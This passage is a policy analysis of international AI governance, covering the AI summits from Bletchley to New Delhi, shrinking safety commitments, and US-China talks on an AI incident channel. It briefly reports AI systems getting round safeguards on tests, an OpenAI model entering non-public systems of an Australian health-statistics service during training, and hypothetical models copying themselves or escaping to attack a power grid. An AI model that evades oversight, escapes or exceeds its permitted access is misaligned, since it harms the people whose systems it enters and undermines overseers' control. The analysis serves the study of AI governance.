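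It is hard to show that either review has changed what a government does. The best evidence is probably from California, where experts appointed by the governor drew on the first International AI Safety Report in their 2025 advice on frontier AI, and the legislature cited that advice in SB 53. But the legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, before the full report came out, and the governor had vetoed it. The report may therefore have influenced the contents of SB 53, but it was not why the state wanted a law.

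Bengio, the report's chair, also helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, so the report's ideas may have reached the code through him. The UN report is too recent to judge fairly, and no government has clearly based a rule on it. The panel's next report is due before governments meet in New York in May 2027. A government could show the panel's value there by naming one finding and explaining what it had changed as a result.

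## Keeping safety on the agenda: the AI summits

The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, which led to the International AI Safety Report, was the first in a series that continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Governments ended each summit with a voluntary declaration. The series has no treaty, secretariat or fixed mandate, so every host chooses the title, the guests and most of the agenda.

A host can organise an AI summit within months, the date gives officials a deadline, and presidents attract more attention than a committee does. But a new host has no duty to continue what the last one began. Britain called the first summit to discuss severe risks from frontier AI, so the later declarations are a fairly good test of whether a voluntary process keeps its purpose when the host changes.

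### What each host wanted

Britain's aim for the summit was to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The governments there warned of catastrophic harm from deliberate misuse or from models that do not do what people intend. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, including safety tests, more openness from developers and more expertise inside government. They also agreed to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. But each country could choose its own policies, and the governments promised to act on frontier risks only "as appropriate".

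South Korea hosted the second summit with Britain in May 2024. The organisers had already dropped "safety" from the event's name, and leaders gave innovation and inclusion equal weight with safety in the title of their declaration, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), prepared the way for the network of AI safety institutes.

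Ministers went further the next day. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU, but not China. The ministers described two severe risks. A model could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers also hoped to have proposals on the thresholds at which such risks become severe before the Paris summit began. This was the most concrete aim governments set at any of the four summits.

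France named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it partly to attract money. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI the day before it opened. Most of the summit's statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), concerns access to AI, open models, jobs and energy. One short paragraph covers safety, in which the signatories "commend" the first two summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to reliable information. They listed four other events for follow-up, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on ethics.

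India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India wanted to spread the benefits of AI, and the New Delhi Declaration covers seven themes, among them skills, science and affordable access. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments agreed that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and they endorsed voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not mention the earlier summits or the next one.

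### What survived from one text to the next

| Safety commitment | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise severe risks from frontier models | Yes | Yes, with examples | No | No |
| Build shared evidence about them | Yes | Yes, through safety institutes | Partly: support for the UN's scientific panel | Partly: security "remains important" |
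| Test models for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Get developers to be more open | Yes | Yes | Partly: "work on AI transparency" | No |
| Develop thresholds for severe risk | No | Yes, before Paris | No | No |
| Meet again to continue this work | Yes, in 2024 | Yes, in France | Other events only | No event named |

In Seoul, governments took up everything from Bletchley and added the thresholds. In Paris, they took up only two of the six commitments, and those only in part. They had therefore dropped most of the commitments before they met in New Delhi.

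The commitment on thresholds had a deadline, which makes it the clearest example of a commitment that governments dropped. Experts had discussed thresholds, including at the OECD, and companies had separately promised to set their own. But the Paris statement contains no proposal for thresholds and no explanation for the omission.

The verbs also became weaker. In diplomatic language, to "note" something is to acknowledge it without supporting it. The Paris signatories noted the earlier safety commitments, and in New Delhi governments took note of a charter, two playbooks and several other voluntary initiatives. When "note" replaces "resolve" from an earlier text, somebody has probably abandoned the commitment.

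### Whether weaker texts attract more signatures

Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 28 at Bletchley. An obvious explanation is that governments sign more readily when they have to commit to less. If so, a strong safety agreement is likely to have few members.

India's IT minister first announced that 86 countries and two organisations had joined the New Delhi Declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three more countries joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The latest list from the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia was apparently the last to join.

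AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives the French presidency's figure, but the Canadian copy of the declaration lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. A third list, in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), includes Estonia twice and a company, Hugging Face.

A better test is to follow the same governments through all four summits.

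| Text | Countries that signed | How many of the 28 Bletchley countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 | 28 |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 | 25 |
| Paris | 58 | 22 |
| New Delhi | 90 | 26 |

The number of the original 28 that signed fell from 25 in Seoul to 22 in Paris, when it should have risen if weaker wording attracted signatures. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States signed at both Bletchley and Seoul but not in Paris. All the growth in signatures came from countries outside the original group, 36 of which signed in Paris and 64 in New Delhi.

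The share of participating countries that signed also fell. Every country at Bletchley accepted the declaration, although it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Participants came to Paris from more than 100 countries, though some may not have represented governments, and 58 countries signed. The number of signatories therefore rose mostly because more countries took part.

But the guest list affects the wording, because a host who wants 90 signatories has a reason to leave out anything that might put some of them off. Nobody knows whether Bhutan or Bolivia would have accepted the Seoul wording, since nobody seems to have offered it to them. They might have, just as New Zealand, according to the UK government, joined the Bletchley declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

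The hosts' interests probably mattered more than the new members' objections. France has a leading AI company in Mistral and wanted investors. India had hundreds of millions of potential users and relatively little computing power, so it had good reason to care most about affordable access. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final New Delhi text. It already had no safety language, so the omission was not a last-minute concession. However, the draft was marked "revised", so a government could have objected to an earlier version.

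### A stronger text with fewer signatures

Safety returned to the agenda in September 2026, but outside the summit series. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders jointly called for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, after AI systems had got round the safeguards on tests. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), 21 countries and the European Commission backed the appeal.

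Macron then hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It contains much of what the 2025 Paris statement lacked. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments offered whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories also committed to incident reporting and early warning systems that build on existing arrangements, but left open whether they need a new mechanism for cooperation.

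The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The text contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

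The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. That is better evidence that stronger texts attract fewer signatures than the total is. Nine governments signed, a tenth of the number in New Delhi, but only about 50 people took part in the meeting, so most of the 90 governments that signed in New Delhi probably never had the chance to refuse.

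### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported on the day that neither government had immediately explained why it did not sign. Britain then cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. A government spokesperson added that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

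The American reasons for refusing to sign in Paris have to be inferred mainly from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit.

Britain wanted more on security and clearer governance, while the United States wanted less regulation, so France could hardly have satisfied both by changing a few words. Restoring the Seoul commitments might have made the United States even less likely to sign.

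Both countries signed in New Delhi, where the text was very different:

- The Paris signatories had supported human rights, gender equality and measures against market concentration. None of these appears in the New Delhi declaration.
- In Paris they had backed the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue. In New Delhi they referred only to "existing international and other initiatives".
- The New Delhi text adds respect for national sovereignty and repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary or non-binding.
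- Sustainability had been in the title of the Paris statement. In New Delhi it became mainly a matter of energy efficiency and cost.

These changes address most of what the United States probably disliked. They do much less to address Britain's objections, because the New Delhi declaration is even vaguer about governance and offers only general support for security. Britain may have signed mainly because refusing would have offended India for no benefit. The two countries had signed a trade agreement seven months earlier, and the declaration required nothing of Britain.

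China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine also supported the same text. Governments that disagree about so much are unlikely to have made each other any promise that matters. Of the four declarations, only Bletchley has both explicit language on severe risk and the signatures of the United States and China.

### Lost purpose or needed inclusion

Critics had noticed the change at the Paris summit, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called a missed opportunity. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that discussion of AI risks had been sidelined and that many experts worried about deeper divisions between countries. On this view, the summits were the only place where leaders regularly discussed catastrophic risk, and that discussion gave way to subjects that the OECD, UNESCO and the UN already covered.

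Supporters of the change reply that the first summit was too narrow. Three African countries signed at Bletchley, seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. AI will affect their citizens, so these governments can reasonably expect an AI summit to address access and jobs. Supporters can also argue that safety work has continued in the institutes' network, which meets whether or not leaders mention safety.

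The argument for inclusion is a good reason to invite more countries and add subjects, but not to drop safety from the agenda. A hospital in Mozambique would probably be less able to recover than one in London if criminals used a frontier model to attack its computers, so Mozambique has at least as much interest as Britain in thorough testing before release. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, which suggests that poorer countries do not necessarily see safety as a concern only for rich ones.

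The institutes' network is only a partial substitute. Its engineers can compare tests, but they cannot commit their governments to thresholds.

The nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016 kept to their purpose better. There were also four, in three countries, but they always concerned keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Governments brought their own pledges and reported at the next summit on what they had done. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium by the 2012 summit, and did so. It helped that President Obama was committed to the series throughout, and that uranium is easier to count than safety measures. Even so, AI summits could copy the progress reports without a treaty. If the Paris statement had been required to begin with an account of the Seoul thresholds, France would at least have had to explain their absence.

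### The next summit, in Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the second UN Dialogue in New York. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The return of the word "safe" is encouraging, but "use" could exclude what developers do while they train and test a model.

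The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to lead the preparations. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and states that sponsors will not influence the agenda. Gianotti's experience may help, since CERN has kept governments paying for shared research for more than 70 years.

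Switzerland also wants to emphasise the participation of developing countries and make AI governance practical, as the minister Albert Rösti explained in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The programme is still open, and governments, companies and researchers can hold preparatory events. A government that wants the Seoul thresholds back on the agenda should raise them at these events, because by June the host will probably have a draft that few delegations want to reopen. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026) and, like earlier hosts, can choose another subject.

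## Keeping the United States and China involved

Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the next two summits, can put frontier safety back on the agenda, but they have little authority over the companies that matter most, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. The US and Chinese governments can act forcefully when they want to. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The EU's AI Office has a law written for this purpose but has so far only sent questionnaires.

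A safety agreement needs both the United States and China. It would not cover most frontier AI development if the United States stayed out. If China did not join, American officials would fear losing their lead, and a Chinese developer could still publish the weights of a dangerous model for anyone in the world to download.

### Why each side is tempted to cheat

Both countries would suffer from an AI catastrophe, but each also wants to win the AI race. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that this combination "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Companies also worry about falling behind. When Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

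The invented numbers below show the problem. Each government decides whether to make its developers finish safety tests before releasing a frontier model. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China requires tests | China skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States requires tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States skips tests | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

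If China requires tests, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by skipping them and taking the lead. If China skips them, the United States gets 0 by testing alone and 1 by skipping them too. Skipping is better either way, even if both countries have promised to test, because a promise doesn't change these numbers. China faces the same choice, so both end up with 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both tested.

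Verification can change them. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a state before its untested model gives it a lead. If they do, the other state drops its own tests and both get 1. Cheating on a rival that tests is then worth, on average:

5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 5 − 4*p*

This is less than 3 if *p* is more than one half. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch all violations, but they have to catch them early, because a state caught a year after release has already benefited from its lead. Verification makes a deal safe to keep, but both governments still have to want one. If each expects the other to skip the tests, both will skip them, because a government that tests while the other doesn't can never get more than 1.

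*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes checks that could reveal a forbidden training run. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and the developer would keep records that explain how it produced each snapshot. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. These checks would not show whether a developer had tested the finished model properly. For that, inspectors would need access to the model or the test results.

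Repeated dealings can also discourage cheating, if each side eventually learns what the other did. If the two governments face the same choice with every new generation of models, and one violation ends cooperation for good, a state that cheats gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, the state can expect four more, so it would lose 8 points to gain 2. At 30 percent, it can expect less than half a round more, so cheating would leave it better off.

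This is why talk of a decisive race does so much damage to cooperation. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters that September, according to ABC News. A government that believes one generation of models will settle the competition has less reason to cooperate now, because it sees no future cooperation to lose.

The table leaves out the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each country that skips tests adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 30 points. Each decision to skip then lowers both countries' scores by 3 points on average. The United States would get only 2 points by skipping tests while China tested, less than the 3 it gets if both test. If China skipped the tests, the United States would still do better to test (−3 instead of −5). Both governments would therefore want to test even without an agreement. Their choices depend heavily on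 how dangerous officials think the models are, and shared scientific evidence could change that belief more easily than it could change their desire to win.

### What Washington has changed since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. This gave the companies' White House commitments some legal support and let American diplomats ask other countries for measures the United States was taking itself. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The reporting requirement ended, but NIST's guidance and the federal institute's testing agreements remained in place.

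The United States changed course more sharply at the UN. It drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. But in September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Five months later the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. It also announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, having rejoined only in 2023. Leaving UNESCO will probably make little difference to American AI policy, because UNESCO's recommendation is voluntary. The vote against the panel was more damaging, because the panel could help AI safety mainly by giving rivals evidence that they both trust.

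The same administration moved towards more control at home. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

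These measures overlap with what companies promised at Seoul and are backed by a real penalty. But they add little to international cooperation because other governments do not know what the tests are. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials were still withholding the details. Foreign regulators cannot rely on a test whose method and pass mark are secret, and China certainly will not rely on one.

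Trump's statements that autumn varied. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 19 November, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Taken together, these statements suggest that the administration will accept limits that it sets itself or negotiates directly with Beijing, but not limits from a larger body. If so, the UN Dialogue has little prospect of strong American support, and the Council of Europe's convention is unlikely to reach the Senate soon.

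### What China proposes abroad and requires at home

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. The initiative supports human control of AI and testing based on risk. It also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, which in practice means American chip controls. China has continued to link AI safety with access to technology since then.

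China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan added detail on infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is still setting up with 38 founding members. The organisation may appeal to the many governments that put access before safety at the UN Dialogue in Geneva. But because its purpose is to share technology, it is unlikely to require much of Chinese developers. The United States has turned away from the UN's AI bodies and is even less likely to join one that China leads.

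China has been stricter at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of this is censorship, since the rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". The rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover the stage at which a model might escape from a test. Still, Chinese officials already have the power to check models before release and routinely use it, as a testing agreement would require.

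Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists a commentary by the researcher Matt Sheehan with the summary "Beijing regulated AI—and then Chinese AI companies took off." This is a useful counterexample to the claim that regulation must make a country fall behind in AI, though it does not show that regulation helped. Filtering political content, as China requires, also probably delays a developer less than months of tests for dangerous abilities would.

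More recently, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Both governments are therefore using trade law for AI safety. But the country facing an export control can rarely tell whether it is meant to prevent an accident or to hold back a rival.

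### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Agreement on the dialogue's next session and a channel for AI incidents |
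| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | People should take part in military decisions, according to the US side |
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Still to come |

The United States and China conceded little in the Lima statement, because neither was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, and the statement included no way to check compliance. But both governments published it, and it was more precise than most of what followed because it named one decision that AI must not make.

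In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the talks for the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and treated them as a matter of security and technology governance. China saw them more as a way to stabilise the relationship. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took over for the United States in 2026, and the first session under Trump took place that September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention, but they are also used to bargaining, so they could treat a warning about a dangerous model as something to negotiate over, along with tariffs and soybeans.

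Bessent said in May that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead in AI. He also said the United States would put its own best practices in place and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This may have reassured Americans, but it gives China a reason to wait. If the leader writes the rules, a country that expects to catch up should not agree to them yet.

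On 20 September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The negotiators left chip controls out of it, according to Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That was sensible, because the dispute over chips could have blocked everything else. Six days later, both governments announced the channel and a further session of the dialogue.

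The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly in wording. The White House promised a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI" in both places. This may only reflect Trump's preference for calling AI "super intelligence". But if American officials later took "SI" to mean only the most powerful models, China's version of the channel might cover a serious accident with an ordinary model while the American version did not.

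The dialogue's next session was due in November. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but public accounts of their meeting do not mention a session of the dialogue, and neither government seems to have announced one since.

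Bessent, the US treasury secretary, reported the main result on AI from the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the other two. The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed.

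BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement that neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account supports. It is better to disregard this claim until a government publishes such guardrails.

Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the change as one of several tests of the détente. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 in mid-December, where tariffs will take up some of their time.

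### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent wants a channel through which either government can quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes pointed out that the public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents count or what either side should do after an alert.

A recent accident shows why it is hard to set the threshold for reporting. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The United States would have to report this to China if the threshold were a model acting outside the systems it has permission to use, but not if it were serious harm. The first threshold is better for AI safety because it produces warnings before anyone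 gets hurt, but it would also make the United States admit more failures to its rival. Australia would not receive a report under either threshold, because the channel would connect only Washington and Beijing.

EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who warned that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. For example, if an American model escaped during a test and broke into the network of a Chinese electricity company, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. Telling China it was an accident would help only if China believed it, and a real attacker would say the same thing. The United States would also have to provide evidence that an attacker would not want to give, such as the addresses the model was using, logs of what it had done and proof that the developer had shut it down. The two governments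 should agree beforehand on what evidence to share, because nobody will want to negotiate that during an emergency.

The Cold War hotline is a helpful precedent. The 1963 agreement between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and the route of the cable, but the two sides did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of particular events, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which may make such refusals less likely.

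Governments also have to learn of an incident before they can report it. California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for a channel meant to prevent a misunderstanding within hours. Each country would need a domestic rule requiring developers to tell the national government almost immediately.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A shared form for reporting incidents would be a good place to start, and the two sides could test it on accidents that are already public. If Trump and Xi leave Miami without naming an office on each side to receive alerts, the channel will probably still not work in practice.

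### Whether the two powers must agree first

Many people who want strong AI rules think the United States and China have to make a deal before anyone else can. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 supports this view. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks, and more than a hundred other states then joined. Negotiating the text with all of those states would have been much harder.

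But the three governments could detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, so they did not need inspectors on each other's territory. Nobody can detect a skipped AI safety test that way. France and China also did not join the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere. A deal on AI between two powers could have the same gap if a capable developer moved to a third country.

Others think that wider frameworks have to do the preparatory work for an agreement between the United States and China. They can point to the institutes' joint exercises. If the two countries agreed to stop any model that failed a test, they would need a testing method that neither could manipulate, and they could learn from the many mistakes that engineers elsewhere have already made. Ideas may also spread from wider frameworks. In September 2024, many governments called for human control over nuclear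 weapons in a voluntary text from Seoul. China did not endorse it, but two months later Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden. This is weak evidence of influence, because the United States, Britain and France had already taken that position in 2022, and the two leaders may have agreed on it without considering the Seoul text.

When a reporter asked whether China's dialogue with the United States was enough for global governance, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China would also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Pursuing both suits Beijing, which has many more supporters on AI at the UN than Washington does, but it is also reasonable.

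The United States and China must go first on restraint, but preparation does not have to wait for them. An international vote will not persuade either country to delay a frontier model while it suspects the other of cheating, and neither has promised the other such a delay in seven years of wider frameworks. Test methods, incident forms and scientific assessments take years to develop, and the two countries' leaders may be ready to use them for only a few months, perhaps after a bad accident. The nuclear test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but scientists had already spent five years working out how to detect explosions.
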